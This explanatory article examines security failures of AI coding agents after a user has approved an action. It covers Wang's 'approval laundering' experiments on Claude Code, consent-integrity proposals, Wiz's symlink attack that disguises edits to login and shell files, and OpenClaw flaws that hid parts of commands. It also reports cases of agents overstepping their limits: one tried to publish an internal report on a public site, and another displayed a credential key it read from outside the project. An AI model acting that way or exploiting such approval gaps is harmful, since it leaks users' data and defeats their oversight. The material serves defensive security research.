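# Security failures of AI agents after a user has approved an action

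## What does a user approve when an AI agent asks for permission?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as a file editor, a command line or an email account. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are a common kind. They can run on a programmer's own computer, where they edit files and start other programs with the programmer's access rights. A wrong action can destroy work or leak a password, so these products often ask the user before they act.

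Security failures can occur even after a user has reviewed and approved an agent's request. The request may describe the action incorrectly, the approved command may do more than its text indicates, or the agent may apply an old approval to something new. Judging any of these cases requires knowing what the user agreed to, which varies considerably between kinds of approval.

### The approval loop

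A language model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) simplifies the process to four steps: the model proposes an action, the harness checks it, a human approves it and a tool executes it. The paper is a single researcher's working draft and has not yet been peer-reviewed, but its description of the process matches the vendors' documentation.

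Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a web shop. The model edits the code and then writes a tool call to run the project's tests. A tool call is one proposed action, made up of a tool's name and its arguments. Here the tool is the command line and the argument is `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project.

The harness now compares the call with its rules. Anthropic documents three kinds for Claude Code: deny rules block an action, ask rules require the user's approval, and allow rules let the action through. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. If no rule matches and the command is not on a built-in list of read-only commands, an approval prompt appears, at least in the mode that Anthropic calls Manual. The example in the documentation shows a short description, "Run the test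 suite", then the command itself, then four answers: yes; yes, without asking again for commands of this kind; yes, with a switch to automatic review; and no. If the user answers yes, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day.

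The harness enforces the rules. If a user tells the model never to touch a certain folder, that instruction will influence what the model proposes, but not what the harness allows.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of protection in Codex. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit where a command can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, Codex works inside the project folder without asking, has no network access, and asks when it needs to go beyond those limits. Wang's claim that the human checkpoint is the entire security boundary is therefore too strong for Codex. Wang still has a point, because many of the requests that reach a Codex user are requests to step outside the sandbox, and approving one removes some of the sandbox's protection for that action.

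Claude Code has a sandbox that users can turn on. Anthropic warns that without it, a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's own account can, including outside the project folder. Claude Code asks the user before its built-in file tools work outside that folder, but it doesn't block them if the user agrees.

### The forms of approval

The narrowest form of approval covers a single action. If the user approves `npm test`, the tests run once, and the agent must ask again before the next run.

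The "don't ask again" answer creates a grant, a permission that the harness stores and applies to later actions without asking. If the user picks it for `npm test *`, Claude Code writes an allow rule into a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that project. The asterisk stands for any text, so the user has approved a set of commands, most of which nobody has written yet. Anthropic limits this somewhat. The harness offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, and an approval for editing files expires when the session ends.

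Users can also write allow rules by hand, and many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. It counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent because an interpreter will run any program it is given.

Folder trust is approval of a whole folder. A user who opens a colleague's project for the first time sees a dialog about whether to trust the folder, and accepting tells the agent that the folder is safe to work in. Claude Code saves the answer for that directory, except in the user's home directory, where the answer lasts for one session. Codex may stay in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. Because the dialog doesn't name any specific action, it is hard to tell how much the user has agreed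 to.

Users who would rather review changes at the end can set a permission mode for the whole session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's accept-edits mode lets the agent create and edit files in the working folder without a prompt, and run a few file commands there, including deletion. The bypass-permissions mode removes nearly all prompts. Anthropic advises using it only in containers and virtual machines, where a mistake cannot damage the real computer, but it also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode.

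Approval can also come from another model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews proposed actions in the user's place and blocks those it rates as unsafe. In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and referred the decision to the user. Codex has a similar reviewer agent, but OpenAI leaves it off by default, so requests go to the user.

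This last form has quickly become the normal one in Claude Code. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026, and its documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Many users of the current version therefore see few prompts like the `npm test` one unless they ask for them. They have approved a task in their own words and left the individual commands to the classifier, which reads their messages and the proposed action. The classifier has to decide before the command runs, as a person answering a prompt does.

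### Terms from computer security

A project can contain project configuration as well as code. These configuration files tell the agent which programs to start, which rules to follow and which actions to allow. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a post by the security company Mindgard, lists the main kinds: commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session; instruction files whose text goes straight into the model's instructions; lists of tools that need no further approval; and definitions of MCP servers. When a programmer downloads a colleague's latest changes, they get any new configuration with the new code, so anyone who can change the project can change what the agent does on other people's machines.

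An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. These tools can let the agent query a database or read a calendar, for example. A local MCP server runs on the user's computer with the user's own rights, so starting one executes code there. For this reason, Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for servers defined in a project's configuration, in addition to the folder-trust dialog.

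Prompt injection is an attempt to override an AI system's instructions by inserting malicious text, which may be on a web page or in a file that the agent reads. The model may treat this text as part of its instructions and propose a harmful action. The approval prompt is one place where someone might stop that action. Failures after approval can also happen without an injection. In Wang's experiments, the model carries out a harmless task in an environment that Wang set up so that an approved command would have an extra consequence, with no injected text or hostile user.

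A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder somewhere else. Most programs treat the link as if it were the item it points to, so an edit to what seems to be a note inside the project can change a settings file outside it. Claude Code's permission check therefore looks at both the path the agent requested and the path it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both paths match, while a deny rule applies if either one does.

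Even then, the link can change after the check. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if the check still held. A link might lead to a harmless file when the harness checks it and to a private key when the harness opens it. Anthropic's answer is to confirm, when the file is opened, that the path still leads to the approved location. The time between check and use can also be much longer. Mindgard applies the same term to folder trust, where the user clicks to trust a folder on the first day and every later session relies on that click. The vendors concerned do not accept that this is a vulnerability.

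Such disagreements depend on the threat model, a vendor's statement of which attacks its product is meant to withstand and which are the user's responsibility. Hacking contests need similar rules about which attacks count. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes the rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, where contestants could attack the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A valid entry had to work through material the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a project, during common use. The organisers ruled out attacks that needed a permission-less mode and manipulations of the model that crossed no security boundary.

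Reports of such flaws often cite a CVE, which is a public identifier for one vulnerability, and a CWE, which is a catalogued type of weakness. For example, CVE-2025-59536 identifies a flaw in older versions of Claude Code, and its type is CWE-94, code injection. A CVE number doesn't show that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

### What counts as a post-approval failure

A post-approval failure is a security failure in which a user's real approval allows an action or effect that the user did not see or did not authorise. An effect is anything an action changes or reveals when it runs, including anything done by programs it starts.

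The definition excludes actions that no one was asked to approve. If an agent in bypass-permissions mode deletes a database, the harm may be severe, but there was no approval that could have failed. The definition also excludes harmful actions that the prompt described accurately and the user knowingly approved. If someone reads that a command will erase a folder, agrees, and loses the folder, a closer match between prompt and action would not have prevented the mistake. A user who approves an accurate prompt without reading it is harder to classify. This is a real danger, but the harness ran the action it had shown, so the failure lies in the user's attention.

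"Authorise" is harder to define than "see". Wang assumes that a grant covers only the session in which the user gave it, unless the configuration explicitly extends it. Wang calls this a research stipulation that does not follow from Claude Code's interface. According to Anthropic's documentation, a saved "don't ask again" rule also applies to future sessions. A user who knows this has authorised the later use, but to a user who thought the answer applied only that afternoon, the same use looks like a failure. The definition alone does not determine which reading should count.

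One borderline case is a prompt that appears after the action has already run. The flaw behind CVE-2025-59536 comes close to this. According to Rashidi, a user who started Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder saw the usual trust dialog, but code from the project could run before the user accepted it; the flaw affected versions before 1.0.111. The user had not yet approved anything, so there was no approval to misuse. But the user still believes that clicking "yes" or "no" decides whether the code runs, and the protection fails much as it does when an approval is misused, because the action runs before the check that should control it.

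### Where an approval can go wrong

A mismatch between the action a user approves and what actually happens can arise in what the harness shows, what it records, or what the computer executes. Binding is the check that the executed action is the one the user approved.

A person deciding whether to approve an action often has only the prompt to go on. Wang points out that the prompt's description line may be self-generated text. A command can also run exactly as approved even though the person never understood what it was. Whether a prompt appears at all can depend on how a tool describes itself. Codex always asks before a destructive call to an outside tool if the tool declares itself destructive, but this rule offers little protection when the tool's author omitted the declaration.

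The harness keeps a record so that it can recognise the approved action later. The record may hold an exact command, a pattern, or the location of a folder, and each can cover more than the user had in mind. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of `devbox run`, which runs other commands inside a prepared environment. A user who has watched it run tests might permanently allow `devbox run *`, and the rule would then match any command after `devbox run`, including one that deletes the whole working folder.

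Execution can go wrong even when the command was displayed accurately and the approval recorded exactly. In Wang's example, a developer approves a `git commit` command, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, with a fixed message. The project has a hook, a script that runs before every commit, which adds all changed files to the set. Later in the session, the agent issues the same command again. By then the developer has edited a scratch file that was never meant to go into the history. The harness checks that the new command exactly matches the approved one and runs it, and the hook adds the scratch file to the commit.

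## How can the executed action differ from the approved one?

In the `git commit` example, the agent ran exactly the command the developer had approved, but a scratch file still ended up in the project's history. Comparing the approved command with the executed one would therefore miss the failure. Wang's formal account catches it by treating the command and its consequences as separate things to check.

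Git, which records a project's history, normally saves only the changes that someone has already selected, or staged. In Wang's test project, git already tracks two files, one with source code and one with scratch notes, and the notes contain an unstaged edit. The approved command is `git commit -m "wip"`, where "wip" is a short message, but the project's hook stages the scratch notes just before git saves the commit.

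### The formal account

The obvious definition compares one approved action with one executed action. Wang started there and gave it up, because it breaks down for a grant such as `npm run test *`. When the user approves that pattern, there is no specific command yet to compare anything with. Wang therefore describes the grant and the later call separately. The grant, $G$, has five parts:

$$G = (\text{principal},\ \text{agent},\ \text{session},\ \text{tool},\ \text{scope})$$

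The principal is the person who gave the permission. The agent is the process in which they gave it, and the session is the conversation in which they gave it. The tool might be the command line. The scope is the text of the permission, which can be one exact command or a pattern. In the example, a developer permits the main agent to run `git commit -m "wip"` on the command line in the current session.

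A call, $c$, is an action the agent proposes later:

$$c = (\text{agent},\ \text{session},\ \text{tool},\ \text{arguments})$$

The agent and session are now the ones that issue the call, and the arguments are the action's details, such as the literal text of a command.

$D_G(c)$ is a true-or-false test of whether the grant $G$ covers the call $c$. $\sigma$ is the state of the computer when the call runs, including any installed hooks and the settings that determine which program a command name refers to. $E(c,\sigma)$ is the set of effects the call has in that state, including those of any programs it starts. $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$ is the set of effects the grant permits for that call.

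Wang's name for the failure is approval laundering. It occurs when the harness runs a call without asking again and at least one of these two conditions holds:

$$\neg D_G(c) \quad \text{or} \quad E(c,\sigma) \not\subseteq \mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$$

The sign $\neg$ means "not", so the first condition holds when the grant does not cover the call. The second holds when at least one effect is outside the permitted set.

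For the commit, $D_G(c)$ is true because the agent, session, tool and text all match the grant. The second condition also holds, because $E(c,\sigma)$ includes saving the scratch notes and $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$ does not. If the hook were missing from $\sigma$, the same call under the same grant would cause no problem. The definition includes $\sigma$ because the command alone doesn't determine what happens.

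### Calls outside the grant and effects beyond it

The two conditions describe different failures, and a harness would need different information to detect them.

First, the agent may execute a call that the grant never covered. Under Wang's test, a grant that names an exact command covers only calls that match it character for character, and a grant that is a pattern covers only calls that begin with its fixed part. The call must also come from the same agent in the same session, unless the user's configuration explicitly extends the grant to others. For example, the developer may approve the commit, and the main agent may then hand the job to a subagent, a second agent that it starts for part of a task. Even if the subagent issues the identical command, $D_G(c)$ is false because the agent has changed. Claude Code still runs such calls because its matching rules do not compare agents.

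The hook produces the other kind of failure, in which the grant covers the call but not all of its effects. Comparing commands, agents or sessions cannot reveal it, because they all match. A harness could detect it only by knowing what the commit would do in this project. Wang's proposed defence, a signed approval token, can therefore stop the subagent but not the hook.

The hook was already in the project when the user gave the grant, so this is not a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Wang points out that a harness checking for hooks or scripts added since the approval would find none. The failure also doesn't depend on a remembered permission. Even if the developer approved this one commit in a prompt and the harness ran it a second later, the hook would still add the scratch notes.

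The weak point of the account is $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$, because no general rule determines which effects a grant permits, so somebody has to decide. Wang permits the effects that the grant's text names or that the command directly produces, then excludes one chosen effect in each test. For example, a test program that opens its own test files stays within the grant, while one that reads a particular planted file does not. For the commit, the excluded effect is the hook adding the scratch notes.

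That choice is reasonable, though a developer could fairly disagree with it. Wang describes hooks like this one as a common project convention. A developer who installed the hook presumably wants every changed file in every commit, and may regard the scratch notes as their own oversight. Wang replies that a person approving a command has not necessarily read every script it might trigger. That is surely true of many users, but Wang did not ask any, and says the policy is the author's own rather than a record of what people thought they were approving.

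According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks the user before running a command that moves to a different folder and then uses git there, because git may execute the new folder's hooks. A commit in the session's current folder doesn't trigger this prompt if an allow rule covers it.

### Six classes of mismatch

Wang sorts the failures into six classes. Five correspond to parts of the grant or the call, and the last concerns the approval prompt.

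In scope laundering, a user approves a pattern for running tests, and the test program also reads a file that the pattern doesn't mention. In argument laundering, a user approves an exact command, and something in the project widens what it does, such as a hook that runs during a commit. The two classes overlap considerably. In both of Wang's tests, the approved command starts another program, which causes the unwanted effect. Wang separates the classes only by whether the user would have relied on a pattern or a complete command when approving, and does not claim that the underlying mechanisms differ.

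Temporal laundering occurs when an agent uses an old permission in a new session. For example, a user allows a command on Monday, and the agent runs it on Thursday without asking. Delegation laundering involves subagents and occurs when one agent uses a permission that the user gave to another.

Tool laundering comes in two forms. In the first, the agent uses a different tool from the approved one. For example, it may have permission to fetch a web page with one tool but reach the network through the command line, which nobody approved. In the second, the tool and command stay the same, but the command name leads to a different program. A user might allow `cat`, a standard command for displaying a file, expecting the usual program to run. The computer searches a list of folders in order and runs the first program named `cat` that it finds, which may be a different one.

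In semantic laundering, the approval prompt describes the action misleadingly, for example by leaving out the file that the command touches. The two conditions do not cover this case, because the call can match the grant and have only permitted effects even if the user did not understand what they were granting.

Wang argues that the list is complete relative to the definition, since every part of the grant and the call except the principal has a class. A change of principal would be a problem of verifying the user's identity. The argument depends on choosing the right parts, and Wang initially got that choice wrong. An earlier version of the scheme had no field for the agent, so it could not have distinguished the developer's agent from its subagent.

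### The measurement on Claude Code

Wang tested all six classes on Claude Code 2.1.197. Each test gave the agent a harmless task, a stored permission, and an environment containing a planted marker that only an out-of-bounds action would touch. The tests involved no attacker or user. They ran automatically with permissions Wang had already written into the settings file, so nobody saw or answered an approval prompt.

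Each test had 19 or 20 valid runs. Wang counted a run as a failure if it met the condition chosen for that test, such as the scratch notes appearing in a commit.

| Test | Failures in valid runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Temporal | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Tool: same name, different program | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
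| Delegation | 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 75.4% to 99.1% |
| Argument | 9 of 20 | 45% | 25.8% to 65.8% |
| Semantic | 2 of 20 | 10% | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Tool: different tool | 0 of 19 | 0% | 0% to 16.8% |

Twenty runs leave wide uncertainty about the true failure rate, even when every run has the same result. Wang uses the Wilson method, which for 20 failures in 20 runs gives a lower limit of $20/(20+1.96^2)$, or 83.9%, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% interval. For 0 failures in 19 runs, the upper limit is 16.8%.

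The argument test is the most informative because its result varied from run to run and Wang explains why. In eight of the nine failures, the agent issued the approved commit command unchanged. In the ninth, it appended `git status`, a harmless command that lists changed files. In ten other runs, the agent tried a narrower commit that named only the source file, and Claude Code denied it because its text didn't match the approved command. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit.

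So every commit that Claude Code allowed contained the scratch notes. The 45% therefore mostly reflects how often the model happened to type the approved text. It is a poor measure of how often a harness check would catch the hook, since no check tested for it. Claude Code's strictness about wording also didn't help the user. It refused a command that asked for less than the approved one, then allowed the approved one, which had a wider effect.

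Wang classifies the run with the added `git status` as a call outside the grant, and infers that Claude Code's matching tolerates extra text after an approved command. Anthropic's documentation suggests a simpler explanation. Claude Code checks each command in a chain separately, and read-only git commands need no permission, so the grant would have covered the commit and `git status` would not have needed one. The ten narrower attempts fit this explanation too, because nine of them also ended with a harmless command, and Claude Code denied them for the commit part.

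The scope result shows a limit of command-based permissions. Anthropic warns of a closely related one in *Configure permissions*, an earlier edition of the documentation. Rules denying access to a file do not apply to a script that opens the file itself, so Anthropic recommends using the sandbox to block that access. If an approved test program contains an instruction to read a file, running the program will read it. One run would have been nearly enough to show this, and the other 19 mainly show that the model reliably runs the tests when asked.

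The temporal result, 20 of 20, is much weaker than it looks. Wang's test started with a rule already in the settings file, standing in for an earlier approval, instead of recording a permission in one session and using it in another. Claude Code's rules do not include the session they came from. The result also counts as a failure only under Wang's policy that a permission ends with its session, which is stricter than the terms of Claude Code's "don't ask again" option.

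The stored rules in the temporal test and the test with the substituted program both allowed `cat`, but Wang does not discuss whether the agent needed a rule to run it. Both editions of Anthropic's documentation list `cat` among the read-only commands that Claude Code runs without a prompt in every mode. If version 2.1.197 worked that way, the agent could have run the command with no stored rule, and the temporal test would not even show that the old permission let the call through.

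Program substitution is still a serious gap. Claude Code ran `cat`, a command for displaying a file, but the program that ran under that name also wrote to a configuration file. In one run, the model declined to use its read permission to change a file, writing that this would be a backdoor. But it had already run the read command, which it considered safe, and that had changed the file. If `cat` needs no approval, however, the failure was in the harness's list of safe commands, and no user approved the action.

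In the delegation test, the task told the main agent to hand an approved script to a subagent. Wang's policy counts the subagent's run of the script as a failure because the stored permission did not mention subagents. However, a person who wrote the task would hardly be surprised by that run. The scoring checked that the script had taken effect and that a subagent had made some permitted call, but not that this call ran the script. Wang inspected the test's design by hand and thinks the subagent's call did run it.

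The zero in the table comes from a test in which the agent had permission to fetch pages from one website and the task asked it to reach a different address through the command line. Claude Code denied every attempt, which shows that permission for the web tool doesn't extend to the command line. The test does not show that web rules limit network access in general. Anthropic warns that if the command line is allowed, the agent can still reach any address through it.

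To test for semantic laundering, Wang checked whether the prompt's description mentioned any part of the name of the file the command touched. Two descriptions in 20 did not. A description could name the file and still mislead the reader about what would happen to it, or omit the name and still be clear. Wang calls the measure a proxy and draws no conclusion about how often people would be misled.

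### How far the results generalise

These rates call for caution because Wang built the environments to contain the problem. The hook, the test script and the substituted program were all in place before the agent started. The rates describe what Claude Code does when it meets such a trap, and Wang makes no claim about how many real projects contain one.

The runs were also not independent, because each one inherited the plugins and settings of Wang's computer, and all 138 valid runs began with a summary of a previous session as well as the task. That summary could have influenced which commands the model chose. This matters most for the argument test, where the outcome depended on the exact wording of a command. The intervals in the table assume independent runs, so they understate the real uncertainty. Wang says the rates shouldn't be treated as properties of Claude Code until someone repeats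 the tests on a clean machine.

The scoring has had only a limited check. Wang reviewed five runs for each original test and could see the automatic verdict for each run. The review found that the program had been marking a run as safe if Claude Code denied any call in it, even when an earlier call had already reached the marker. Correcting this raised the scope result from 16 of 20 to 20 of 20. The draft discloses the mistake, but an outside reviewer might find others, and nobody has yet published a replication.

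All the results come from one product and one model. Wang tried to repeat the work on Codex 0.154.0 but could not. In the mode that runs without a user, Wang could not observe approval decisions for individual calls, and so could not compare them with the executed actions. Wang was also unable to access OpenAI's documentation to check whether this was intended or a mistake in the set-up.

The draft establishes fairly well that the mechanisms exist. The hook and test script examples are convincing without statistics, because the sequence of events shows that the approved text was unchanged and did not mention the effect. The percentages are much less well supported, and the temporal and delegation figures depend heavily on accepting Wang's policy about what a permission covers.

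### Consent integrity and related definitions

Wang assumes a well-behaved agent, but Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, including the text it shows the user. For an approval to be meaningful in that case, Weng argues, the rest of the system must guarantee a property called consent integrity. This property adapts a principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires the document on the screen to be the one that is signed.

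Consent integrity has four conditions. Let $A$ be the real action and $R(A)$ the description that the user sees.

1. A trusted program outside the agent must produce $R(A)$ from the action itself, without relying on the agent's account of it.
2. $R(A)$ must reveal the facts that matter for security, such as a network connection, the reading of a password, irreversible deletion, or a write outside the project folder.
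3. The description and the user's answer must travel over a channel that the agent cannot alter or answer.
4. No different action $A'$ may run under the consent the user gave for $A$.

The commit shows how this differs from Wang's account. The fourth condition holds, because the agent runs the same command the user approved. It is less clear whether the second holds, because the scratch notes are inside the project folder and adding them to a commit is not on Weng's list of facts that the user must see. A system could therefore satisfy consent integrity, read literally, while the hook added the notes to the commit. Weng also covers cases that Wang's two conditions leave out, especially an agent that deliberately misdescribes what it is about to do.

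Weng accepts that the second condition is an ideal, since no program can work out the consequences of every possible command. In the practical version, the system must show every relevant fact that its analyser (the program that inspects the action) can reliably extract, and must apply an "uninspectable" or "high-risk" label to anything the analyser cannot classify. The aim is to prevent silent bypasses, in which a dangerous action goes through with neither a warning nor such a label. The hook would be acceptable under this version if the prompt included a warning that the system could not determine everything the commit would do.

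Weng built a prototype of the analyser, the display and the check that the executed action is the approved one. The property also depends on the agent being unable to bypass the trusted program or interfere with the channel to the user, which Weng assumes but did not implement. Weng did not run the prototype with a commercial agent. The prototype refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval, which Weng presents as a demonstration that the check works, not as an empirical finding.

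Weng tested the analyser on two public collections written by others. The first is a catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs, from which Weng generated 1,330 commands. The prototype let 10.0% of them pass as harmless, always because it trusted the program involved. The second contains 28,798 examples of normal use, of which the prototype labelled 87.0% uninspectable. Trusting fewer programs would let fewer abusive commands pass, but it would also label more normal commands uninspectable. Users who saw that warning on most normal commands would probably stop reading it, so the practical version of consent integrity is hard to make useful even though its definition is easy to satisfy.

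*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a definition close to Wang's first idea: a person approves what they understand as operation A, and the product uses that decision to release a materially different operation B. The definition also requires an attacker who can cause the mismatch and who could not have achieved the same result without the approval. Wang's commit doesn't meet this requirement because nobody planned the mismatch. It might if a hostile contributor had planted the hook, because Kumar counts any surroundings that materially change an operation's effect as part of the operation.

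Kumar found mismatches between approved and executed actions in three released products, none of them among the coding agents that Wang discusses. In Agno AgentOS, an administrator saw and approved a mock transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor, but the product transferred 2,000 units to another recipient. Kumar had identified no corrected release by 10 September 2026. LangGraph Agent Server also executed an altered action in one configuration, where someone other than the approver could change the pending action. A stricter permission policy prevented this. In OpenClaw, the approval view showed only part of a command, but the product ran all of it; the next release rejected the mismatch. A fourth product, OpenAI's Agents SDK, refused the altered action. Kumar repeatedly tested fixed program behaviour, so these results, unlike Wang's percentages, don't depend on a model's output. The approvals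 were again scripted, so the tests don't show whether a real person would have noticed anything wrong.

Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from the word "effect". *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) requires an approval to be bound to the exact effect. This rule is modelled on European payment law, under which a payment code becomes invalid if the amount or the recipient changes. But the paper uses "effect" to mean a standardised description of the call: the tool, its arguments and some context. The system computes a digital fingerprint of that description and executes only a call with the same fingerprint. This works well for a payment, because the user can tell most of what will happen from the amount and the recipient. But `git commit` would have the same fingerprint with or without the hook. In Wang's terms, such a system checks the call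 but not $E(c,\sigma)$.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closer to covering the hook. It requires separate authority for the details of a call, for the effect of any content that the receiving program will interpret, and for making the call at all. It treats shell commands, package files and installation hooks as content that can change behaviour, even when they look like plain data. For the commit, this would mean approving the change that git would actually make in the project's current state. A trusted program would have to work out that change beforehand, and the paper does not claim that such programs are complete.

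*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026) gives the broadest definition, which requires the whole chain from instruction to execution to reflect what the user intended. One of its four requirements is that every tool or script keeps to its declared interface and documented behaviour, with no hidden side effects. This would rule out a program disguised as `cat` that writes to files. It is unclear whether the commit breaks this requirement, because running a project's hooks is part of git's documented behaviour. The developer never meant to save the scratch notes, but may have known that git runs hooks.

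## When does the approval prompt misdescribe the action?

In Wang's commit test, the command text was accurate, and the problem came from what git did when the command ran. The approval prompt itself can also be faulty. It may name a different file from the one the agent will change, omit much of what a "yes" allows, or appear only after the agent has acted. Researchers found all three faults in widely used products in 2026, and vendors have since fixed many of them.

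### A harmless name for a sensitive file

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks a coding assistant to set it up. The project's instructions call for an edit to a settings file. The assistant asks permission to edit that file and the developer agrees, but the edit changes a different file, one that controls who can log in to the computer.

*GhostApproval*, a report published by the cloud-security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes an attack in which the approval prompt misdescribes the action. The attacker includes a symbolic link in the project, gives it the name of an ordinary settings file, and points it at a sensitive file outside the project. In one demonstration, the edit to the sensitive file gave the attacker lasting remote access without a password. In another, it changed a command-line start-up file, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

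Wiz tried this on six assistants. All of them followed the link and wrote outside the project, but they differed considerably in what they showed the user.

| Assistant | What the user saw | When the file changed | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request to edit the project's settings file | After approval | Anthropic rejected the report; newer versions show a warning |
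| Cursor | The proposed changes, under the settings file's name | After the user clicked Accept | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request with the link's location | After approval | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option | Before the user could respond | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | In progress |
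| Augment | No request | Without any approval | In progress |

Only Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity obtained the user's approval for one action and then used it for another. Augment failed by never asking for approval. It also followed links when reading, and in one test it opened a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and displayed a key from it in the chat. Wiz gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that each product could fail this way but not how often.

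Wiz describes the problem using two catalogued weaknesses. CWE-61 covers programs that follow a symbolic link to a file outside the area where they should stay, which is how the edit reaches the sensitive file. Programmers have known about this weakness for decades, and Wiz cites earlier cases in package managers and container software. CWE-451 covers user interfaces that misrepresent critical information, which is why a careful user would still approve the edit.

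Classified under CWE-61 alone, the flaw would look like an ordinary file-handling bug. An approval prompt should be able to catch such a bug, because a user who sees that the edit will change the login file can refuse it. In Claude Code, however, the prompt read only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Wiz argues that this turned an escape from the project folder into a failure of informed consent. The argument is sound for the three products that requested approval before writing. It also suggests two separate repairs. A harness can block writes outside the project, or it can find where the link leads and show the user that location.

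### What the model had already worked out

In several of Wiz's tests, the model had identified the real target before the edit. Claude Code described the supposed settings file in its reasoning as a symbolic link to Claude's own settings, but the prompt showed only the link's name inside the project. Amazon Q also identified the link in its reasoning but wrote through it anyway. Augment stated in its chat that the file was a configuration file for zsh, a common command-line shell, and then made the edit without a prompt.

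Wiz quotes the same sentence about zsh for both Claude Code and Augment, so one of the attributions may be a mistake. The finding about Claude Code doesn't depend on that sentence, because Wiz also quotes the separate remark about Claude's settings.

Wiz concludes that the agent knew and the user didn't. A simpler explanation is that the harness builds the prompt from the tool call, which contains only the path the model asked for, without using the model's reasoning. This would explain the mismatch without any concealment by the model, but it is an inference, because Wiz did not examine how the products generate their prompts.

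Copying the model's reasoning into the approval prompt would also be the wrong fix, because a prompt injection could make the model write a false explanation. Weng's first condition for consent integrity instead requires a trusted program to derive the description from the action itself. This is easy for a symbolic link, since the harness can look up the link's target through the operating system.

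Wiz reports that Claude Code, from version 2.1.173 onward, resolves links and warns the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped earlier, in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz sent its report. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because Wiz lists its finding against the later version 2.1.42. The early warning may not have covered every case, but neither company explains the difference.

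### Commands that the prompt shows only in part

A prompt can also mislead by showing the user only part of a command. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lets people control their computers by sending it messages from a phone. It began as a weekend project in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by late April 2026, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*. They attribute much of its appeal to people being able to install it without technical knowledge. Such users are poorly placed to notice that part of a command is missing.

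OpenClaw's approval prompt could leave out part of a command until version 2026.2.24 fixed the flaw. An operating system receives a command as a list of separate pieces, which OpenClaw converted into a single line of text for the user to approve. NVD's *CVE-2026-32052 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, describes commands that hand a short script to a shell and then add further pieces after the script. The approval text looked harmless, but when the user approved it, OpenClaw also ran a hidden command in the added pieces. Kumar's tests of released products included an OpenClaw mismatch of this kind.

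Severity ratings for this flaw vary widely. Wiz's *CVE-2026-32052* rates it 9.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the standard scale and 5.8 under version 4.0, while the advisory text in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, rates it moderate. The lower ratings seem easier to defend because the attacker has to get a command presented to a person, who must then approve it.

OpenClaw had similar faults both before and after this one:

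- On macOS, a confirmation window showed the first 240 characters of a message, but OpenClaw acted on the whole message. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26320*, an attacker could use blank space to push the harmful part out of view. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.6 to 2026.2.13.
- On Windows, extra pieces at the end of a command could run without appearing in the approval text. OSV's *GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr* (2026) adds that the audit text had the same gap, so someone who checked the record later would also have seen only the harmless part.
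- OpenClaw dropped spaces from the end of a program's name when it displayed and recorded an approval, but kept them when it ran the command. As VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.25* explains, this meant that a different program could run from the one the user saw.
- Before version 2026.3.11, the prompt could display a script that OpenClaw had extracted from a command instead of the full command. OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) classifies this as CWE-451, the same interface weakness that Wiz found in the coding assistants.
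- Before version 2026.5.18, OpenClaw shortened very long commands in the prompt but ran them in full, according to GitLab's advisory database.

These bugs are different but have a similar origin. OpenClaw showed the user one version of the command and executed another, and an attacker could use each difference between the two to hide something. Fixing one difference left the others in place.

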